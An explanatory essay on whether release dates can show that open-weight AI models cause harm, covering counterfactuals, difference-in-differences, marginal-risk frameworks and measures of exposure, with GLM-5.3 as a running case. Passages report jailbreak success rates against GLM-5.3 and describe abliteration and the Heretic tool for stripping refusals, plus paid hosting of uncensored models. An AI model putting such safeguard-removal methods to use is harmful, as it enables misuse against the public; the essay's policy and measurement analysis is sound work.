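# Can release dates show whether open-weight AI models cause harm?

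## The argument from release dates, and the ideas needed to judge it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run and modify the model. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, as is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China). People can use a closed model, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models, only through a service that its developer or a partner runs.

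The difference matters for misuse because the developer of a closed model keeps control of it. Brooks (2025) acknowledges this in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, while arguing for open release. The developer of a closed model can watch for malicious use, prevent further training that would unlock dangerous abilities, and cut off a user. With an open-weight model, the developer sees little of what people do with it, and users can remove its refusals, sometimes very easily.

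*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, points out that no one can recall the model either. Each download is a complete copy, so if the developer deletes the original, the earlier copies still work, and so does every modified version people have built from them. According to Brooks, developers had shared more than 140,000 such versions of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen by August 2025.

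A release therefore happens once, on a specific date, so it can look like an experiment. Someone treating it as one would count the cyberattacks, frauds or other harms before and after that date, and use the difference to decide whether the model was to blame.

### The two forms of the argument

People who defend open release tend to argue that a model's release was safe because nothing happened afterwards. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, recently made a version of this argument about GLM-5.3. Z.ai presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying that the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. It posted the weights for download on 28 August, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports. Over a month later, Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He believed GLM-5.3 had reached the level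 of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its skill at hacking. He concluded that even an open-weight release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine".

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reprints and revisits that passage. Lambert had expected an open-weight Mythos to lead to more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends and not a sudden jump. The passage was a response to forecasts such as that of the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals "would be an actual disaster". A quiet month is some evidence against a forecast of immediate disaster. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that a release adds some harm, because a moderate increase could easily be indistinguishable from normal monthly variation. The quiet ended with a run of critical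 software flaws that commentators named "Black October". By 30 October, Lambert still largely held the original view but admitted to being nervous about it.

Lambert applied the same reasoning to a longer period in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April 2026. Alarm about open models had risen in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, and again in 2023, when it released GPT-4, and Lambert wrote that both waves "came and went".

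The opposite form of the argument holds that harm rose after the release, so the release was dangerous. Azhar (2026) comes close to it in *The internet's Wuhan moment*. Writing on 23 October, Azhar described an internet under relentless attack and explained the timing by saying that Anthropic held Mythos back in April, but "capabilities trickle down". This explanation relies heavily on the attacks having come after the ability spread.

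Many of those who warn about open-weight models argue from what the models can do rather than from release dates. Saxe does use a date in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, writing that attackers who wanted to use AI agents in earnest met "serious friction" before the release of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and that nothing stood in their way afterwards. But Saxe compares attackers' opportunities before and after the release and does not count attacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, the Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for safeguard bypass (jailbreaking), which means getting a model to help with a request that its safeguards should refuse. They report that simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3,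 which is a reason to want the result repeated elsewhere. Even if the result is accurate, it shows what attackers could do with the model, not how many of them did it.

Some harms can be linked to open models through known uses, with little need for release dates. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, judged that people had overstated the evidence on biological and cyber risks. They also pointed out that people had already used open models to make vast amounts of child sexual abuse material and of sexual imagery of real people without their consent. Release dates become important when nobody can see which tool an offender used, as with most cyberattacks.

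### Why the answer matters

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found shorter lags on its own cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, the lag had been six to ten months.

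Those months may give defenders time to prepare. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, it gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Security researchers quoted in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* also thought that companies using closed models to patch their systems might stay ahead of attackers using open ones. Lambert, who does not favour restrictions, called the delay "a total blessing" in the April essay, but asked how much of the most important software people could fix in that time.

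The delay before an open-weight release protects people only if the release adds harm, in which case each month of delay prevents some of it. If the release adds none, a policy that lengthens the delay has only drawbacks. According to Brooks, users, businesses and researchers come to depend on a few large firms for capable AI and cannot inspect or adapt the models they rent. Brooks finds little evidence that open models have materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and concludes that governments should restrict them only on specific and compelling evidence of harm.

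In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander (2026) recommends against spending political effort on a ban now, and expects governments to act quickly after a first, smaller disaster. Even this plan of waiting works only if people can tell whether an open-weight model caused the disaster. If they blame an open release for harm that closed models caused, they will ban the wrong thing, and if they miss a real effect, they may not react at all.

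### The counterfactual

The harm caused by a release is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred if the model had been released later or not at all. Nobody can observe that alternative course of events, which is called the counterfactual.

Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, shows what it looks like to spell the comparison out. Greenblatt guesses that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. The figure is relative to a world in which nobody releases such models with open weights and closed models have high-quality safeguards against this use. Change the second condition and the number changes, because if closed models would help the same amateurs anyway, the open-weight release adds less. (The risk that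 it adds to that from closed models and older technology is its marginal risk.)

The estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Greenblatt calls it very uncertain. Most of the expected deaths come from a small rise, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt takes to have killed around 30 million people. In more than 99 years out of 100, such a release would cause no pandemic, and the death count would be much the same as without it. For harm of this kind, an observer should expect to see nothing happen for a long time, whether the release was dangerous or harmless.

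More frequent harms, such as fraud or intrusions into computer networks, are easier to study by counting. The simplest method is the before-and-after comparison, which compares the harm recorded before a release with the harm recorded after it, without a comparison group. Both forms of the argument from release dates rely on this method. It uses the earlier months as the counterfactual, assuming that harm would have stayed at its old level without the release.

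That assumption fails whenever there is a confounder, meaning something else that changes around the release date and also changes the recorded harm. A confounder can raise the count and make a harmless release look dangerous, or lower it and hide real damage. Lambert reasons this way about one of October's incidents, a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Hackers have robbed the cryptocurrency industry throughout its history, so another large theft is weak evidence that AI has caused new harm.

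### Difference-in-differences

A comparison group can give a better estimate of what would have happened without the release. Difference-in-differences is a method that takes the change in a group exposed to the release and subtracts the change over the same period in a less exposed group. Suppose a new open-weight model is good at attacking one kind of software and poor at attacking another. Organisations that run the first kind are the exposed group, and those that run the second are the comparison group.

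| Monthly reports of attacks (invented) | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Comparison group | 80 | 100 | +20 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +10 |

A before-and-after comparison of the exposed group gives 30 extra reports a month and attributes all of them to the release. But reports also rose by 20 in the comparison group, where the model was of little use to attackers. If the same background forces were at work in both groups, they account for 20 of the 30, and the release accounts for the rest:

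(130 − 100) − (100 − 80) = 10

The difference between the two answers matters in practice. If the effect held steady, delaying the release by six months would mean 180 fewer reports in the exposed group by the first answer and 60 fewer by the second.

The method can also find harm where the simple comparison finds none. Suppose instead that the exposed group stays at 100 reports a month while better patching brings the comparison group down from 80 to 70. If patching improved just as much in the exposed group, its reports should have fallen to 90, so difference-in-differences again gives 10 extra reports a month.

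This estimate depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that both groups would have changed in the same way without the release. In the table, this means that the exposed group would have gone from 100 to 120, a figure that cannot be observed. The true effect would be zero if attackers were already turning towards the exposed group's software and its reports would have risen by 30 anyway, and 25 if its reports would have risen by only 5. Analysts can use formal tests to check whether the two groups moved together in the months before the release, but this does not guarantee that they would have continued to do so without it.

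We also have to specify whether "alike" means by the same number of reports or by the same percentage. The comparison group's rise from 80 to 100 is an increase of 20 reports, or 25%. If background forces raise reports by the same percentage in both groups, the exposed group would have reached 125 without the release, and the effect shrinks from 10 reports to 5. We can't tell which version is right from the table alone. We need to know how the harm arises, for instance whether attackers add a fixed number of attempts to each group or increase attempts in proportion.

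Subtraction removes a confounder that affects both groups equally, but not one that affects the exposed group more. With open-weight releases, four confounders deserve the most suspicion. The first is progress in closed models, which improve in the same months and often at the same tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, notes that the researchers who found October's most serious flaws, in the web software PHP, used OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. The second is misuse of closed models. The US government agency NTIA acknowledges that people may get round their safeguards too, so a harm that looks like the work of an open-weight model may have come from a closed one. The third is reporting lags, which move events across the release date. According to Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, the security firm Calif found its way into PHP in early August, before GLM-5.3's weights were available, but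 the public learned of it only in late October, so a count by date of disclosure would place it after the release. The fourth is rising attention, which can raise the count even when harm has not increased, because publicity about a new model leads victims, journalists and investigators to look for AI in incidents that they would earlier have recorded as ordinary crime.

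## Deciding what the release is compared with

The harm a release caused depends on what would have happened without it. The developer might have withheld the weights permanently or for only six months, and other developers might or might not have released equally capable models in the meantime. Each alternative gives a different figure for the harm, so researchers have to choose one before they count anything. Their choice defines the target effect (the "estimand" in statistics), which is the exact difference they are trying to measure.

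Four alternatives to an open-weight release come up in the debate:

- The developer never releases this model, and everyone else carries on as before.
- The developer releases this model later, and everyone else carries on as before.
- All open-weight models of this ability come later, whoever makes them.
- Only closed models exist, and nobody can download a capable model at all.

A company deciding about its own weights can release them now, later or never, but it can't choose what its rivals do. Only governments, or developers acting together, could delay every model of a given ability. Nobody can bring about a world with only closed models any more, because too many people hold copies of the older open ones. Such a world is still the right comparison for judging whether open weights in general have made ours more dangerous.

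The argument about time for defenders requires comparing release with a delay of the whole class of capable open-weight models, because defenders run out of time when attackers can download a sufficiently capable model, whoever made it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 alongside GLM-5.3 in this class. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3's weights, defenders would have gained only the time until a competitor matched it. The lags AISI measures also describe the class, since they run from the best closed models to the leading open ones.

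### One release or the whole class

If a rival is going to release an equal model anyway, a release only brings the harm forward. Its effect is the extra harm in the months before the rival arrives:

Effect of one release = Σ (Hₜ − Nₜ), summed over months t = 1 to T

Here Hₜ is the harm in month t with the release, Nₜ is the harm in that month without it, and T is the number of months until a rival releases an equal model.

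Suppose the release leads to 20 extra harmful events a month and the rival is four months behind. The effect of the release is then 4 × 20 = 80 events. A six-month delay of the whole class would deny attackers the ability for all six months, and so prevent 6 × 20 = 120 events.

| Alternative to releasing now (invented figures) | Months without an open-weight model of this ability | Fewer harmful events in the first year |
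|---|---|---|
| The developer releases two months later | 2 | 40 |
| The developer releases six months later | 4 | 80 |
| The developer never releases | 4 | 80 |
| All models of this ability come six months later | 6 | 120 |
| Only closed models exist | 12 | 240, plus any harm from older open-weight models |

A developer that waits six months prevents no more events than one that never releases, because the rival's model comes out after four months in both cases. The developer's delay prevents 80 events, while a delay of the whole class prevents 120. A critic who blames the developer for 120 events therefore overstates the effect of its decision by half, and someone who opposes a class-wide delay because it would prevent only 80 understates its effect by a third.

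If the rival releases on the same day, T is zero and neither release has any effect by this formula, although the two together add 20 events a month. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives a legal parallel in which a worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause cancer. Each company can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill without its contribution, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. An effect of zero for one release therefore doesn't show whether its developer acted responsibly.

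Even a perfect study of recorded harm would give only the monthly rate of 20 events. The number of months to multiply by must come from the length of the proposed delay, or from a judgement about when the rival would have released its model without the first release. That date may differ from the one we observe. Greenblatt points out in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* that published weights can reveal technical advances to other developers. If the rival learned enough from them to finish in four months instead of seven, the first release brought the harm forward by seven months, and its effect is 140 events.

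### Harm that outlasts the head start

The formula covers only the period before the rival's model appears, which assumes that from then on harm would be the same with or without the first release. But attackers who have had a capable model for four months keep the tools they built, the skills they acquired and the modified versions of the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that most people who misuse a model don't need to know how to remove its safeguards, because one professional team can do it and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. If these tools, skills and modified models cause five extra events a month for six months after the rival's release, the effect of the first release rises from 80 events to 110.

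The rival's model may also be a poor substitute even if it scores as well on tests. Williams and colleagues examine this problem for companies that loosen their models' safeguards after a competitor has done so. Loosening them leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more damage in combination. The same conditions apply to an open-weight release. If they fail, part of the release's effect continues after a rival has caught up.

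Lasting effects can also reduce later harm. An early release may frighten companies into fixing software they would otherwise have neglected. Delaying the whole class should also do more than postpone attacks, if defenders use the time to make repairs. If six months of repairs reduce the extra harm after the delayed release from 20 events a month to 15, and this lasts for six months, the delay averts 150 events instead of 120. The case for delay depends largely on those additional 30, and so on how well defenders use the time. It is safer to add up the differences over a fixed period, such as two years, than to stop at the rival's release.

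### The marginal-risk framework

The best-known attempt to put such comparisons in order is a framework by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It deals with the marginal risk from intentional misuse, builds on a method from computer security, and has six steps:

1. Identify the threat. An analyst says who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources, since a lone hacker and a government work differently.
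2. Establish the existing risk without open models. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before they had AI models, and a single Telegram bot using earlier techniques produced more than 100,000 such images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, rewards for reporting software flaws, and laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A language model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little. An image model that people can train to depict a particular person adds much more.
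5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk, including with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of them, on targeted phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity, contained no evidence of marginal risk. The incomplete studies are not necessarily wrong, but they are insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the danger. Tse and colleagues write in November 2026 that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

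Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images considerable, because open models had already caused demonstrated harm and good defences were hard to find. They judged the marginal risk of automated discovery of software flaws low, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this and assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. That second judgement was reasonable in February 2024, but it can't be carried over to a model as good at finding flaws as GLM-5.3.

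"Marginal risk" can refer to more than one target effect. Kapoor and colleagues define it by comparing a world with open models to one with only closed models and older technology, but the fourth step of their framework allows other baselines, including hypothetical ones. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration uses a narrower definition in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, smaller AI models, and models whose weights are already public. The comparison with already public models makes sense for an agency considering restrictions, because restrictions can only affect future releases.

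Developers often use the narrowest comparison, between one new model and those already available. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology it did at most slightly better than existing open-weight models. They concluded that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss was limited. This supports a claim about one release, though it rests on tests of ability, not recorded harm. It can't show how much harm open-weight models of that level cause together.

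### How small risks add up

If each developer compares its new model with those already released, every release can look acceptable while the total danger keeps growing. Suppose a government tolerates any release that raises harm by less than 10%, and each new model raises it by 5% over the previous level. No release exceeds the limit, but after ten releases harm is 63% higher than before the first (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

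The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning for successive open-weight releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI (2023 technology, for example) or with one that already contains the most dangerous models available. The second baseline rises with every release. The paper found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

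The blog post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and rejects marginal risk altogether as an excuse. Ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in a month add about 10% between them, and a company can stay under any limit on marginal risk by making the same progress in smaller steps. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which generally favours measuring marginal risk, warns of a similar danger in counting models that competitors are expected to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will. The formula for one release is open to this abuse, because a developer that expects a rival's release next month can report almost no effect, and so can the rival.

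These objections are strong reasons not to treat low marginal risk as enough to justify a release, but they don't show that marginal risk is the wrong thing to measure. In the invented example, 5% is the correct figure for each release and 63% for all ten, and the mistake is to use only the 5% when deciding about all ten. NTIA used marginal risk to avoid treating open models more strictly than equally dangerous alternatives, but it also says that the existence of other unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

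The usual remedy is to compare releases with a fixed baseline. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* asks companies or regulators to settle on a stable level of tolerable risk first, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging open-weight releases against previous ones. But when the evidence is recorded harm, an older baseline makes it harder to tell how much harm there would be today without open models, because more other things have changed since.

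### What governments have concluded

NTIA published its report in July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government to collect evidence, track how long open models take to match closed ones, and prepare to act if the risks grew. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after the dangerous models had been released.

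This is no longer policy. President Biden's executive order had required the report, and President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*. A new order in June 2026 set up a largely voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* reports that it disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing" for releasing them. In August, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the framework did not cover open models but might later. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said restrictions on Chinese models were a separate matter still under negotiation.

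The European Union has not settled on a baseline either. Williams and colleagues read its code of practice for general-purpose AI as letting companies take existing open models into account when choosing security measures, but find it unclear whether companies may also do so when choosing safety measures.

One American proposal fits none of the four alternatives. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) mentions reports that officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. (Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes such bans.) The weights would stay online and criminals would keep using them, but companies that obey the law could no longer use them, even to defend their own systems.

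### Gross harm, net harm and actual use

Because defenders also use open-weight models, any figure for harm needs to be identified as gross or net. Gross harm is the harm attackers do with a model that they would not have done without it. Net harm is gross harm minus the harm defenders prevent with the same model. As an example of defensive use, NTIA cites security tools built on open models, which a company can run without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

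The 20 extra events a month in the invented example could result from 35 additional attacks and 15 that defenders prevented. Delaying the class by six months would then avert 210 attacks but allow 90 that defenders would have prevented, which again leaves a net reduction of 120. Counts of successful attacks show only the net figure. A net figure of zero could mean that the model had no effect, or that it caused a great deal of harm to some people while protecting others.

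The balance can also shift over time. Tse and colleagues argue that open release lowers net risk only if defences spread and improve faster than attackers gain access to better models. An attacker may be able to use a new model within days, while a large organisation needs months to repair its software. An eight-week study could therefore find net harm where a two-year study finds a benefit.

Net harm still leaves out benefits unrelated to preventing the harm in question. Greenblatt estimates deaths from biological weapons for a whole class of open-weight models, and weighs them against helping outside researchers study how to keep AI under human control and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these gains probably outweigh the deaths but are too uncertain to justify campaigning for release. Someone who accepted the estimate of deaths but doubted the gains would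 reach the opposite conclusion, so even a precise measurement of harm would not settle whether to release the models.

The effect of making a model available also differs from the effect of using it. Suppose there are 100 criminal groups, and ten of them use a new model to carry out two extra attacks a month each. Availability then adds 20 attacks a month across all 100 groups, while use adds two a month for each group that uses the model. If all the groups used it and gained as much, there would be 200 extra attacks a month. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates something close to this last kind of effect, because it defines marginal risk as the risk added when all attackers in a scenario make full use of AI. That estimate is useful for planning defences, but it would overstate the effect of a release if most attackers ignore the model. NTIA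 thought that many might ignore it, because hackers whose existing methods work have little reason to spend time on new ones.

A developer decides only whether a model is available, so the effect of availability is what matters for a release decision. A comparison around a release date can measure this effect. Evidence of use, such as a seized computer with the model on it, doesn't reveal it, because if the criminal would otherwise have committed the same fraud with a closed model, the open model's availability added no harm. Availability can also have an effect without any misuse, for instance if companies strengthen their defences because they read about the release.

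## Dating the release and measuring access

A model becomes available in stages, and each stage gives access to different people. Anyone comparing harm before and after release has to choose among at least six dates.

Developers usually announce a model before they release its weights. Nobody can use the model yet, but attackers learn what is coming and defenders have a reason to hurry. The weights may follow weeks later or not at all. GLM-5.3's weights came two weeks after the announcement, and a September ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category for models with "weights promised, not shipped".

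Hosted access lets people use the model on the developer's computers, as they would a closed model. Someone planning misuse can try the model, but the developer can monitor the account and block it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a stage of hosted access as a possible safeguard, because a developer who notices unexpected uses can still change its plans.

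Publishing the weights ends the developer's control over access, but few people own the equipment to run the largest models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000.

Cheap third-party hosting lets people use an open-weight model without running it themselves. Other companies download the weights, run the model on their own machines and charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. Someone who wants to misuse the model then needs only an account, and the host may monitor use less closely than the developer would.

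Smaller versions of a model run on ordinary computers, where no host can see what people do with them. Some are the same model with its weights stored less precisely to save memory (quantisation). Others are new, smaller models trained to imitate the large one (distillation). Either method can remove some ability, so a small version may lack the skill that made the original worrying. Small versions can appear soon after a release. Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, and in March Willison, a programmer and blogger, ran its seven-billion-parameter version on a laptop. When Tencent released its Hy3 model in July 2026, official compressed versions followed within eleven days, according to the *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026).

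The remaining date is when the first version without refusals appeared. One way to make such a version is abliteration, which identifies and suppresses the pattern of activity inside the model associated with refusing. This used to require a working knowledge of how language models are built. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the firm 10a Labs, describes how a free tool called Heretic reduced it to a single command in November 2025. People without suitable hardware can pay for access to a model that has already been modified. Venice.ai sells access to one for $0.20 per million input tokens, and heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes a start-up that also makes money from models without refusals.

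### Which date to use

The right date depends on the target effect.

| Effect to measure | Date to use |
|---|---|
| Announcing the model | The announcement |
| Publishing the weights instead of offering only hosted access | Publication of this model's weights |
| Letting the whole class appear now instead of later | Publication of the first open-weight model of this ability, whoever made it |
| Letting websites distribute versions without refusals | The day the first such version appears |

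A world with only closed models has no date of its own, because open-weight models have been accumulating for years.

Hosting by third parties, small versions and versions without refusals all result from publishing the weights. A study of the effect of publication should therefore begin its "after" period at publication, even if most misusers can't get a usable version until a month later. If that period began with the first version without refusals, any harm in the first month would count as "before", which would raise the baseline and shrink the estimated effect.

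Another weakness of the later dates is that users influence when modified versions appear, whereas developers decide when to publish the original weights. 10a Labs found that some people who repackage models take requests from users. If criminals' interest in a model brings modified versions out sooner, harm may rise afterwards because of that interest rather than the versions themselves.

### Measuring exposure

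Since access spreads gradually, a study also needs to estimate exposure, the number of would-be misusers who had or used the model each month. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers rely on four substitutes.

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, publishes a download count for each model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) says that by 23 May 2026 the site had recorded 24.8 million downloads of DeepSeek-R1 and 20.6 million of Llama 3.1 405B, more than for any other models of over 250 billion parameters. Download counts can be higher or lower than the number of users. Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's files, so automated tests and repeated downloads inflate the figure. But a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and the count excludes downloads from other websites. The Llama figure is for the base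 version. The version trained to follow instructions, which is easier to use, had only 3.9 million downloads.

Token counts are closer to a measure of use. OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many different models, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, compared with 7.18 trillion in a similar week a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). GLM-5.3-Flash, a variant of GLM-5.3, accounted for 12.2 trillion, or about 6% of the 2026 total. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service, open-weight models processed 56% of all tokens in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

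OpenRouter's count excludes developers' own services, cloud platforms and models that people run on their own machines. This excluded use can be much larger. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, notes that the hosting company Fireworks serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models that customers have adapted. OpenRouter averages 30 trillion a day in total. A careful criminal would also prefer a private machine, so the use most relevant to harm is the hardest to observe.

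A developer's share of tokens can fall even as use of its models grows. DeepSeek's share of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from as much as 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, but its use could still have grown if the total rose to more than about 2.4 times its June level. Meta's share fell to zero by August 2025, but Lambert and Brand had data only for each month's ten most-used open models, so people may still have used Llama models that didn't make the list.

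**Modified models.** Counts of model versions without refusals seem closest to misuse, but they depend heavily on how those versions are defined. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that in July Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Because this is a count of tagged models, it includes some that are too weak to help with a serious crime and leaves out any whose uploader did not use one of the three tags.

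10a Labs searched Hugging Face for a longer list of terms and had GPT-5 sort the results. It found 12,360 relevant repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original models and 8,164 held compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. The rest held blends of several models or harmful training data. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), had identified 11,598 models with yet another method. 10a Labs' monthly figures show production speeding up, from about 89 original models a month before Heretic to 338 a month afterwards. The three totals, in order of date, are 11,598, 12,360 and 6,500, but they don't show this increase because each comes from a different method.

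A new tool, not a new model, caused that jump, so a study that measured exposure with these counts could wrongly blame whichever model came out at the time. More models also do not necessarily mean more use. 10a Labs tracked applications on the code-sharing website GitHub that work with such models, and found that the number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began months before Heretic, as Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, became better established. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, but a language model classified them and no human checked the results.

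Counts can also fall without access falling. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Another abliterated version by the same uploader stayed up, and anyone who had already downloaded the first could keep it.

Researchers can scan the internet for computers that run programs such as Ollama and answer requests from strangers. Some of these servers list the models they hold, so repeated scans can show when a new model begins to spread on private machines, which routing services don't cover. But scans find only computers that their owners have left open, often by mistake, so they miss anyone who has set up a firewall. They also don't show whether the person running a server is a criminal or a student.

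An imperfect measure can still show when exposure rose if it misses roughly the same proportion each month. Lambert and Brand think downloads meet this condition because the other data they examined follow similar trends. But in one of their own examples, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens within about a month of its release, with no matching rise in downloads. A study has stronger evidence of when exposure rose if two or more measures rise at the same time.

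### Effects before the date and long after it

People may act before the date a study has chosen, which economists call anticipation. Companies may repair their software once they hear that a model is coming, and attackers may start early with hosted access or postpone an attack until they have the weights. Suppose there are 100 reports of a type of attack each month, repairs after the announcement reduce that to 90, and it rises to 105 after the weights are published. The increase is 15 reports a month compared with the month just before publication, but 5 compared with the months before the announcement.

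When a developer announces a model before publishing its weights, researchers usually end the baseline before the announcement and leave out the weeks in between. The result then combines the effects of the announcement, the hosted access and the weights. To isolate the effect of the weights, researchers would need to compare the model with one that its developer announced and hosted but whose weights it never published.

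People take time to adopt a model after its release. They had downloaded DeepSeek OCR, a small model that reads text in images, 4.3 million times after 30 days and 21.4 million times after 180. A one-month window would have covered a fifth of those downloads and missed the busiest month, which was the second. Download patterns differ between models. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. On this measure, Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.64 times that level after a week to 9.55 times after 90 days, while MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.16 times to 0.78.

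Harm comes later still, because attackers have to learn what a model can do and build tools around it. When an effect is spread over several later months like this, statisticians speak of a distributed lag:

Extra attacks in month t = w₀Aₜ + w₁Aₜ₋₁ + w₂Aₜ₋₂ + …

Here Aₜ is the number of criminal groups that start using the model in month t, and wₖ is the number of extra attacks each group carries out k months later.

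Suppose two groups start using a model in the first month, five in the second and three in the third. Each group adds no attacks in its first month of use, one in its second and two every month after that.

| Month after publication (invented) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups taking up the model | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra attacks | 0 | 2 | 9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |

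In this example, the model eventually causes 20 extra attacks a month. A study of the first month would find none, a three-month study would find an average of about 4 a month, and a six-month study about 11. Lambert observed that little had changed just over a month after GLM-5.3's release, but one would expect that whether the model was harmless or its effects were delayed as they are here.

A longer window after a release captures more of its effect, but also more of the effects of other events. Between DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025 and the end of July, developers also released Qwen3, MiniMax-M1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). In the summer of 2026, a new model appeared every month: GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Each later model is a confounder in a study of one release. A study of open-weight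 models as a class can count them as part of the exposure, but it must still account for the closed models released in the same months.

### Choosing before looking

So many dates and windows are defensible that a researcher who has already seen the harm data can choose ones that support almost any answer. In a made-up example, a new model has no effect on one type of attack, and monthly reports of that attack from January to August are 96, 108, 90, 110, 100, 84, 112 and 100, fluctuating around an average of 100.

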